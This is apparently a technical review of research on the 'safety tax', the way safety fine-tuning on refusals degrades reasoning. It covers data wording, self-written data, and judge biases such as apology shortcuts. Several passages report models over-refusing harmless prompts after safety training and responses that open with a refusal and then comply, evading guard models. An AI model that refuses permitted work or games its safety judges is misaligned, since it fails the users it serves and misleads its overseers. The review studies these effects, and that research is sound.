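$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model typically gives each token a probability of one half. Training pushes harder on unlikely tokens. When a step makes a token with probability $p$ more likely, it pushes up the token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.99 for a token at 1%.

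### Where the unfamiliar text comes from

A model that needs safety training tends to comply with harmful requests, so any refusal is unlikely text for it. Most helpfulness data instead shows answers to ordinary questions, which the model already tries to answer. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, express the difference with a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that a safety filter accepts, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ be the distribution of those accepted answers. For any distribution $r$ of safe training answers,

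$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

The first term is the smallest shift that can make the model safe on that prompt. If the filter accepts 20% of answers, this term is 1.6. On an ordinary question where it accepts 99%, the term is 0.01. The second term is the extra shift from using answers that differ from the model's own safe ones. It can be large for any kind of data.

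Stock refusals add to this second term. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared how two chat models began their answers to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions, but in more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". The researchers call such refusals "outlier modes", meaning narrow sets of responses that are improbable under the original model and hardly depend on the prompt.

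They also measured the size of the gradient that different replies to the same four harmful prompts would produce in the output layer of Llama-3-8B. A larger gradient means that training on the reply would change the layer's weights more.

| Training reply | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| Fixed, unrelated sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 |
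| Safe reply written for each prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 |

An unrelated sentence produced about as large a gradient as a refusal, while safe replies written for each prompt produced a much smaller one. The large gradient therefore seems to come from the stock wording rather than the safety content. This comparison is close to the control run that the before-and-after studies lacked, but it measures a single gradient rather than the effect on reasoning scores. It also can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of a reply's length or how closely it fits its prompt.

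Other safety datasets are unfamiliar because a different model wrote the reasoning, as R1 did for STAR-1, or because the reasoning ends early. R1-ACT is an extreme case of reasoning that ends early. Of its 959 examples, 859 contain harmful requests. In these, the chain of thought ends after an assessment of the request and a statement that no further consideration is necessary, and the final answer is empty.

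Helpfulness data can also be unfamiliar. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that training on preferred answers from a larger model made summaries much less varied. Summarization doesn't involve refusing, so safety data isn't the only kind that can narrow a model's output.

### Rewriting the data in the model's own words

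The most direct test comes from Xie and colleagues, who call their method distribution-grounded refinement. They asked s1.1-7B to rewrite the chain of thought and the answer from each safety example separately, in its own words. They kept the original text if the rewrite reached 5,000 tokens without finishing or contained phrases such as "rephrase", which suggest that the model was commenting on the task. The rewritten datasets may therefore still contain some original text.

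They then trained all the weights of s1.1-7B with SFT on either the original or the rewritten data, using the same settings for both. The reasoning average below also includes GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

| Training data | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Reasoning average | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 81.0 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 10.2 | 26.6 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 65.6 | 71.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
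| STAR-1, original | 54.3 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 64.4 | 69.7 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 20.0 | 35.2 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 59.0 | 60.0 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting removed 77% of the loss from DirectRefusal, 58% of that from R1-ACT and 20% of that from STAR-1, with little or no reduction in safety. The large gains are strong evidence that wording matters, because the prompts and the decision to refuse stayed the same. The STAR-1 gain is less certain because a small change to the rewriting prompt moved the DirectRefusal average by 2.2 points, not much less than the 3.4 points that STAR-1 gained.

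The method also reduced the reasoning loss on s1.1-32B. Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning average from 68.4 to 47.0, while training on the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1. The rewritten version made the larger model slightly less safe, with 93.9% safe responses compared with 97.0% for the original.

Training on each of the three rewritten datasets still lowered the 7B model's average by 9 to 16 points. Missing answers may account for part of this drop, since the program that scored these tests also produced the conflicting MATH-500 baseline. For example, after training on the rewritten STAR-1 data, the model scored 7.6 on MMLU-Pro, below chance.

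The experiment changed more than familiarity. One DirectRefusal thought went from "I should not answer this question!" to "For safety, I must not answer this question." The new thought is still one sentence with no reasoning, so the improvement on DirectRefusal probably didn't come from longer thinking. But if the model worded the sentence differently in different examples, the data became more varied, and training no longer pushed towards the same few words at every step. In the paper's STAR-1 example, a long, informal chain of thought became a short memo with labels for the decision and the response plan.

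The rewritten text may not even have been much more familiar to the model. The model wrote it when asked to rewrite a given passage, but was then trained to produce it from the harmful question alone. Text that is likely given the rewriting prompt can be unlikely given only the question. Xie and colleagues don't report the perplexity of either version. A useful control would be to have a different model rewrite the same data, which would add variety without using the target model's own style.

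Comparisons across models also fit the hypothesis, but they are confounded too. STAR-1 lowered the average score of s1.1-7B by 17.1 points here, while Wang and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.1 points in R1-distilled models, whose style is closer to R1's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also lost little when trained on SafeChain data. However, Wang and colleagues used a learning rate one-fifth as high, which could also explain much of the difference.

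### Whether larger shifts bring larger losses

Xie and colleagues ran two more experiments with DirectRefusal to see whether reasoning losses grow with the shift. In the first, they raised the number of original examples from 100 to 600, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they held the total at 600 examples and increased the rewritten share from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

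In both experiments, accuracy was higher when the model's answers after training were more similar to its answers before training. Four scores measured this similarity on MATH-500 answers, two based on shared words and two on meaning. With only rewritten data, one of the meaning-based scores averaged 0.802, where 1 is a perfect match.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the similarity scores describe the trained model's output, not the training data. When a model refuses to answer a mathematics problem, its reply gets no credit and has little in common with its earlier solution. Any cause of refusals or broken answers would therefore produce the same correlation. Xie and colleagues attribute the low word overlap to trained models repeating stock safety sentences.

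The two experiments also produced different accuracies for a model trained on 600 original examples, 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, although the results should match. The difference may come from which examples the group sampled or from randomness in training. It is too small to overturn the overall trend, which spans about 40 points, but it makes the exact shape of the relationship unreliable.

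### Refusal from ten examples

The same group trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each dataset. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. Training on the full datasets gave 98.4% to 99.5%. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is harmful, and the researchers conclude that safety training mostly reactivates knowledge the model already has.

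The model also started refusing harmless prompts, though. Before training, it answered all the harmless but risky-sounding prompts in XSTest. After training on ten examples, it answered 51.8% with DirectRefusal, 30.2% with STAR-1 and 43.8% with R1-ACT. With the full R1-ACT dataset, it answered 81.2%, probably because that dataset includes 100 harmless requests, whereas all ten examples in the small sample were harmful. The full DirectRefusal dataset, which adds more examples of the same refusal, did not help, and the model answered 49.8%.

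If most of the safety gain comes from the first ten examples, the next several hundred may mainly reinforce unfamiliar wording. This would explain why reasoning kept falling as the DirectRefusal data grew. Xie and colleagues don't give reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so their results can't show whether stopping that early would avoid the safety tax.

### Why a model might stop thinking on mathematics

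Training on short refusals also affects when a model stops reasoning. A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a special marker, which has some probability of coming next at every step. In DirectRefusal, the marker follows the same six words in all 1,000 examples. The dataset has no long solutions to harmless problems to counteract a general rise in the marker's probability.

Even a small rise in the chance of stopping too early at each token can ruin a long solution. Suppose a problem needs 2,000 tokens of thinking and the model samples each token according to its probabilities. With a 0.01% chance of stopping too early at each token, the model reaches the end 82% of the time, but with a 0.1% chance it reaches the end only 14% of the time. The same rise would hardly affect a short chat reply.

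The start of the chain may be especially vulnerable. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's internal state at the first thinking token can already be used to predict whether it will refuse. Safety training may therefore act largely on the first few tokens, and the model's thinking about a mathematics problem starts at the same point. If the stock sentence becomes likely there, the model can stop thinking before it calculates anything.

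Lee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by removing the reasoning from a model's own refusals while keeping the full reasoning in its answers to harmless prompts. Compared with training on the complete refusals, this lowered the average reasoning score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67.57 to 64.1 and that of Qwen3-0.6B from 44.0 to 42.0. Missing reasoning can therefore lower scores even when the model wrote the refusals itself. The drops are small, perhaps because the harmless examples still included long reasoning.

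Early stopping doesn't fully explain the drop in scores. It should do the most damage on hard problems, which need longer solutions, but DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's score by 36 points on GSM8K and only 18 on the harder MATH-500. Refusals or missing answers would explain that pattern better. Xie and colleagues don't report refusal rates or reasoning length on these tests, so they can't distinguish these causes from early stopping.

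### Safety data that the model writes from scratch

Lee and colleagues generated new replies instead of rewriting existing ones. For each harmful prompt, they told a frozen copy of each model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then collected its reasoning and answer. The copy answered harmless prompts without any added instruction. After a safety classifier removed unsafe replies, the group trained the model on the rest using SFT with LoRA, leaving out the instruction to refuse. The prompts came from SafeChain, so the new data differs from the original SafeChain data mainly in the source of the replies.

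| Model | Start | DirectRefusal | STAR-1 | SafeChain | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 40.62 | 41.69 | 39.86 | 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 63.98 | 65.02 | 60.93 | 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.29 | 74.62 | 73.93 | 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 77.98 | 78.59 | 78.68 | 78.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.77 | 52.87 | 52.20 | 53.54 | 57.30 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.18 | 67.64 | 68.19 | 69.30 | 69.61 |
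| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.68 | 62.94 | 64.51 | 64.07 | 67.57 |

Across the seven models, self-written data raised the reasoning average by about 1.1 points, while SafeChain lowered it by 1.5. The direction fits the hypothesis. But the replies to harmless prompts also had different authors, so the safety text may not explain the whole difference.

Unfamiliarity alone predicts losses poorly in these runs. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 had a perplexity of 7.35 and the self-written data 1.55, but STAR-1 left the model's reasoning average 0.6 points higher. STAR-1 is a much smaller dataset, so there may not have been enough of it to harm reasoning. DirectRefusal also lowered the average by only 1.5 points across the seven models, whereas s1.1-7B lost 39 points when Xie and colleagues trained all its weights. How much the training can change the weights may matter as much as the wording of the data.

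The largest loss in Lee and colleagues' experiments came from training Qwen3-1.7B on safety data written by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which lowered Qwen3's reasoning average by 22.6 points, to about 42. That is about 12 points below the 53.77 scored by the model that wrote the data, so imitating a weaker model does not fully explain the loss. This is good evidence that text from another model can seriously damage reasoning, even when that model is about the same size.

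A fixed set of self-written text also goes out of date as the model changes. On-policy training avoids this by using replies that the current version of the model writes. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026), a frozen copy of the model was given extra safety instructions and supplied target probabilities for every token of these replies. When all the weights were trained on the same data, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than either fixed self-written replies or a different model's replies. The gains were largest in small models, at 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B. Having the model write the data once therefore does not remove all of the avoidable loss.

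Some damage may still come from the safety goal itself. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes on-policy safety training that made models less expressive even though they learned from their own replies. According to the paper, the training pushes a model away from unsafe text without pulling it towards a better answer, which also discourages harmless ways of writing. This loss of expressiveness is hard to explain by unfamiliar text, although it is not a loss of mathematical skill.

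### Whether preference pairs show the same pattern

Unfamiliar text affects DPO somewhat differently from SFT. The SFT loss starts high when the training reply is unlikely, while the DPO loss starts at the same value for every pair. DPO also doesn't always make the preferred answer more likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. But part of each update still pushes towards the preferred answer, and pushes harder on unlikely tokens, so an unfamiliar refusal could cause similar problems in DPO.

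The closest test is in *Index SLM Technical Report*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili. They compared refusals written by people with refusals that the model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse, using each as the preferred answers in safety DPO on a 1.9-billion-parameter model. They report that the human refusals had high perplexity, made the model refuse more often and caused catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. The model's own refusals had none of these effects.

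The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but Li and colleagues give no scores for the comparison. They do report results for the full recipe, which combined self-written refusals with pairs for writing and instruction following. On their own test of more than 300 prompts, the score for mathematics and reasoning rose from 1.951 to 1.963 out of 3, and the score for knowledge fell from 2.218 to 2.123. The recipe preserved reasoning on this small test, but without scores for the alternative, we can't tell how much the self-written refusals helped.

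In a related comparison, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues ran DPO on three chat models, once with ready-made pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and once with pairs chosen from 50 answers that each model had written to the same prompt. Two scoring models picked preferred answers that were both safe and helpful. After DPO, Alpaca's harmful response rate was 66.32% with the ready-made pairs and 58.05% with the self-written pairs. Vicuna's was 7.56% and 3.53%, respectively. Mistral gave almost no harmful responses with either set.

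All three models also kept slightly more of their safety after further SFT on ordinary instructions. For general usefulness, the group measured only how many words the answers shared with reference answers, and that overlap was 1 to 2 points lower after DPO with self-written pairs. The experiment supports using a model's own text to make safety training last, but doesn't show that it protects reasoning. The scoring models also selected for helpfulness, which may have improved the pairs regardless of their source.

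Fixed preference data may become less suitable as models improve. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that read images notice hidden dangers, as when a question about a scene sounds harmless but the obvious answer could hurt someone. DPO on the BeaverTails-V dataset lowered the share of dangers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed from 82.6% to 70.5%. Training on the same data raised that share from 67.5% to 78.7% for the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, which had missed fewer dangers to begin with. The researchers call this limit a preference ceiling, meaning that once a model reasons better than the preferred answers do, training on them holds it back.

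In Qwen3-VL-4B, DPO seemed to teach format more than judgement. Punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities changed most. When the researchers instead put a written safety policy in the prompt, the model missed only 16.7% of the dangers, so it could recognize most of them. But the evidence for a ceiling is limited. A second dataset, SPA-VL, made the older Qwen model 1.8 points worse and the newer one 1.5 points worse, which suggests poor data rather than an effect of model strength. The test also measures awareness of danger, not mathematics or science.

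Research outside safety also suggests that preference data does less harm when the model writes it itself. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. On-policy reinforcement learning reached the same performance with less divergence than SFT or SimPO, an offline preference method similar to DPO. SimPO trains on rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so adding rejected answers was not enough to prevent a large shift. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting mainly to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty.

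Some developers already sample safety pairs from the model being trained. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes drawing four answers per prompt, having a larger model rate their safety, and pairing the best with the worst. The developers drop a pair if one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which limits the length differences that complicate other comparisons. A direct test of the hypothesis could use such pairs in one DPO run and replace only the preferred answers with stock refusals in another. It would then compare the two runs on refusals, missing answers and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. Two matching helpfulness runs, one with familiar preferred answers and one with unfamiliar ones, would show whether the same change in wording does as much damage when the data is unrelated to safety.

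## Tests of judges and preference labels for shortcuts

Safety tuning could damage reasoning through the wording of refusals or through the way developers choose which refusals to reward. In many preference datasets, a judge picks the better answer. The judge is usually a language model that compares two answers or a smaller classifier that scores one at a time. A judge shortcut is a surface feature, such as an apology, that the judge rewards instead of the quality it is meant to measure. If a safety judge rewards apologies and bare refusals, preference tuning could teach a model to produce them too widely, perhaps even on reasoning tests.

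### From a judge's score to a model's habits

Developers often have a judge score several answers to a prompt and pair the best with the worst, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe. Suppose the judge gives each answer a score of $q+ba$, where $q$ is the answer's actual safety, $a$ is 1 if it apologizes and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the size of the judge's bias toward apologies. If two answers are equally safe and only one apologizes, the judge picks the one that apologizes with probability $\sigma(b)$. When $b$ is 0.5, that probability is 62%, which looks like a mild bias.

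DPO can amplify the judge's preference for apologies. The exact solution to the DPO objective scales each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so if the judge's choices follow the probabilities above, the apology alone contributes a factor of $\exp(b/\beta)$. With $b=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, an apologetic answer becomes about 148 times as likely as it was before training, relative to an equally safe answer without an apology. Real training moves toward the exact solution but stops short of it.

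DPO also tends to learn the easiest difference first. An apology looks much the same in every pair, so the training steps that favour it add up. The details that make an answer dangerous have little in common between topics such as medication and explosives, so training steps based on them add up less. Once the apology separates most pairs, the gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ on those pairs is small, and the model learns little from their subtler differences.

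### How apologies change safety verdicts

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured this bias in 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. The researchers paired answers from a range of models, and three annotators compared the answers in each of the 2,303 pairs.

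They then edited answers in ways that should not affect a safety verdict. For the apology test, they put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before an otherwise unchanged answer. In one example, a list of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory follows the apology. Other edits added a fake source or a closing offer of further help, or made the answer longer without changing its meaning. They also swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

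In one test, each judge compared an answer with an edited copy of itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the edited copy's share of wins minus its share of losses. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models. The researchers edited all of one model's answers and measured how many percentage points its win rate changed. These are the results for seven of the judges:

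| Judge | Apology, same answer | Apology, two models | Position, two models | Length, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | −1 |

The paper's headline figure, that apologies can shift preferences by up to 98%, comes from comparing nearly identical answers. When the answers came from two models, the largest shift was 15 points, because real differences usually mattered more than the apologies. Preference pairs could fall between these cases, since answers sampled from a single model tend to resemble each other more than answers from two models.

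In the realistic test, answer position shifted win rates by up to 29 points, more than apologies did. Negative values in the position column mean the judge favoured the second answer. Position bias is easier to remove than apology bias because developers can run each comparison in both orders, which doesn't remove the effect of an apology. Extra length changed win rates by less than 2.5 points and the offer of help by at most 2, while fake sources lowered them by up to 8. Apologies lowered win rates when Command R was the judge, so the bias towards them is common but not universal.

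These edits could still mislead judges that usually agreed with people. The judges agreed with the human majority on 62 to 71% of pairs. Larger models generally agreed more often but were not consistently harder to mislead. A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reason, such as by only looking for apologies in a dataset where most of the safe answers contain one.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. The best jury was Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because the last two favoured opposite positions. It was much less sensitive to the edits than a typical individual judge, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts.

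These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures don't describe current ones, but the problem persists. *When Refusal Looks Safe*, a 2026 paper, examines a refusal-cue shortcut in guard models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used the guard model WildGuard as a reward and saw an apparent rise in missed harm. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise opened with a refusal and then complied.

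### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

A shortcut can also enter a dataset without a biased judge. Some developers skip the judge and assume that a stronger model's answer is better than one from the model being trained. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this approach with six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After SFT on 50,000 UltraFeedback examples and 50,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples, they built several sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and ran three epochs of DPO on each set.

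They measured safety with 100 jailbreak attempts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o scored the reply 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. The table shows success rates for three of the models, and a lower rate means a safer model.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
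| A larger model's | Model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's rejected answer | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 3% | 29% |

Pairs made entirely from a model's own answers, ranked by a reward model, gave the lowest success rate for all six models. Using GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones gave rates at least twice as high. Self-written pairs also did better in a repeat with harmful prompts from HH-RLHF.

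The training loss suggests why. With GPT-4o's answers, it fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while with self-written pairs it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A loss near zero means the model has separated nearly all the pairs. It is hard to learn that quickly what makes an answer dangerous, but the model could learn to tell GPT-4o's style from its own much faster.

Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to label each answer as preferred or rejected, to test how easily the pairs could be separated. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so it does well only if a fairly simple difference runs through the whole dataset. The classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly, but its scores for preferred and rejected answers overlapped when the models had written both.

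Across models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the pairs were moderately easy to separate. The researchers think models learned style instead of safety when the pairs were very easy to separate. When the pairs were very hard to separate, the preferred and rejected answers may have been about equally safe, or the labels may have been inconsistent, leaving little to learn.

But the researchers could not identify the shortcut. In one experiment, which paired preferred answers from the dataset with rejected answers written by a model, attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after removing formatting differences, and 53% after matching their relevance to the prompt. With only 100 prompts per test, most of these changes could be due to chance, and none brought the rate close to that of self-written pairs.

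Another possible explanation is that DPO made the models less likely to refuse. When a pair sets GPT-4o's answer against the model's own, the model's answer is always the rejected one, even if it is a good refusal. These models had already received safety SFT, so they probably refused some of the prompts, and DPO would have made those refusals less likely. The third and fourth rows of the table use the same preferred answers but different rejected ones. Across all six models, the average success rate was 26% with the dataset's rejected answers and 57% with the models' own, which fits this explanation. A style shortcut predicts the same result, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. The results also don't include success rates before DPO, which would show whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or only improved their safety less.

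The same experiments show how a safety measure can depend on refusal phrases. Besides GPT-4o's verdicts, the group reported a keyword measure that counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal. After Mistral-7B-v0.1 was trained on the best and worst answers from six models, 89% of attacks on it succeeded by the keyword measure but only 3% by GPT-4o's verdicts. When the answers came from 11 models, the rates were 14% and 4%. The two versions were therefore about equally safe by GPT-4o's verdicts, but the second used stock refusals far more often. Training that rewards those phrases could add refusals without making a model safer.

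Wang and colleagues ran general tests only after training on UltraFeedback prompts, not after training on the safety pairs. Average scores varied by at most about two points between datasets, but one model's scores on individual tests changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs and 37% after training on pairs with GPT-4o's preferred answers. Its average barely changed because its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 39% to 50%. The other five models showed no comparable drop on MMLU, but the Mistral result suggests that easily separated helpfulness pairs can sometimes reduce knowledge scores too.

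### Low helpfulness scores on safety prompts

A safety judge that only checks for harm scores a bare refusal as highly as one that explains the risk and suggests an alternative. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers to each safety prompt, used Llama Guard to check whether each answer was safe, and had a language model rate its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

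On safety prompts, the model kept passing the safety check, but more than 30% of its answers got the lowest helpfulness score. Sampling more answers did not change the distribution of scores much. The group concludes that the prompts themselves limit how well answers can score, because an answer to a purely harmful request can rarely score well on both safety and helpfulness.

Part of this ceiling comes from the scoring rules. The helpfulness judge is instructed to ignore ethics and not to mark an answer down for being illegal or dangerous. A score of 1 means the answer has nothing useful for the task, so a plain refusal of a harmful request gets a 1. The 30% figure shows that a large share of safe answers contain little that would teach a model to be useful, but it doesn't measure how many answers are bad.

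The group also ran DPO separately for safety, on SafeRLHF prompts, and for helpfulness, on HelpSteer2 prompts. Both runs started from the same SFT-tuned Llama 3 model. The group measured safety as the share of harmless replies on AdvBench and helpfulness as the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.73% | 50.00% |
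| DPO for safety | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 30.00% | 68.32% |

Safety DPO lowered the helpfulness win rate on AlpacaEval by 14 points. Most AlpacaEval requests are ordinary, so the effect reached beyond harmful prompts. But the win rate depends on a judge's opinion of each reply, and shorter explanations, a more cautious tone or unnecessary refusals could lower it without any loss of reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues did not test mathematics, science or coding.

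### When shortcuts harm reasoning tasks

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put known shortcuts into training data and measured accuracy on the task itself. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using SFT, DPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) is a preference method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. In each experiment, the shortcut appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

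The mathematics problems came from GSM8K. The other questions below asked about a passage of text. The table gives the three models' average accuracy with 10% and then 90% of the data affected.

| Shortcut in the preferred answers | Task | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain certain common words | Mathematics | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Final answer is between 1 and 5 | Mathematics | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
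| Contain a date | Passage | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Always "no answer" | Passage | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Most of these shortcuts did little harm. A model that learns to include a certain word or a date can still solve the problem, and the preferred solutions in the mathematics data contained correct steps. Even restricting the final answers to a narrow range lowered accuracy by less than one point with DPO and about five points with KTO. SFT accuracy rose.

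The "no answer" data did far more harm, and it is the closest of these shortcuts to a refusal. It teaches a model to skip the task, so a model that follows the shortcut can't answer correctly. SFT models lost more than three-quarters of their accuracy. KTO's losses differed widely between models, with accuracy falling from 29.7% to 6.9% in the 8B model but only from 34.1% to 31.2% in the 70B model. DPO had the smallest average loss, at 2.5 points, and its largest loss was 6.3 points in the 8B model.

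DPO's apparent resistance may come from lighter training. The SFT runs used three epochs and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, while the DPO runs used one epoch and $3\times10^{-6}$. Shuieh and colleagues also tested the "no answer" models only on passage questions, the kind the models were trained on. A safety judge scores responses to harmful prompts, so a habit of refusing would lower a mathematics score only if it spread to a very different kind of prompt, which this study doesn't test.

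### Shortcuts in helpfulness labels

Helpfulness labels also have shortcuts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that LLM judges of general answer quality can favour longer answers even when those answers are less clear or accurate, and may favour their own writing. The order of the answers also strongly affected their verdicts. GPT-4 was the only judge tested that gave consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases when the order changed.

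The preference for length seems to conflict with the weak effect that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured. They point out that their edits lengthened answers without adding information, whereas earlier tests could also change an answer's quality. Their judges were also deciding which answer was safer, a task where extra detail is less obviously an advantage.

A helpfulness shortcut usually pushes a model to write more or to sound more certain than it should. Neither habit is likely to stop it from attempting a mathematics problem. Writing out more steps can help, as it may have for the PPO-trained models that Ivison and colleagues tested. A refusal rarely earns a high helpfulness score on an ordinary question, so a model seldom learns to refuse from helpfulness labels, even unreliable ones.

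Helpfulness labels also involve choices about safety. UltraFeedback originally rated each answer on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. A version that many developers use for DPO reduces these ratings to one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from that version. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a safety scorer agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below the 50% expected by chance.

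The paper treats this as evidence that the labels favour helpfulness over safety when the two conflict. But the disagreement is small, and most UltraFeedback answers are harmless, so the safety scorer was often comparing answers that were about equally safe. The result is better evidence that UltraFeedback labels don't reward caution than that they reward harmful answers. Training on them does little to teach a model to refuse.

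### From a safety judge to a reasoning score

None of these studies trains a model on a biased safety judge's labels and then tests its reasoning. The link between biased labels and worse reasoning is therefore mostly inferred from the facts that judges often reward apologies, DPO readily learns simple differences, and a model that declines to answer loses points. Lee and colleagues tested an intermediate step by using reinforcement learning to reward Llama-3.1-8B for safe replies to harmful prompts and for not refusing other prompts. In two runs, the trained models won only 22.7% and 34.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the original model. Adding a helpfulness score to the reward removed the loss. They did not test reasoning either.

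The most direct evidence comes from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. One version of the reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard, a guard model, labelled both the thinking and the final answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The training prompts were all harmful, and nothing in this reward discouraged refusals.

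| Mode | Training | Refusals | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | Before | 12.9% | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| | After | 96.6% | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| With thinking | Before | 6.5% | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| | After | 95.2% | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |

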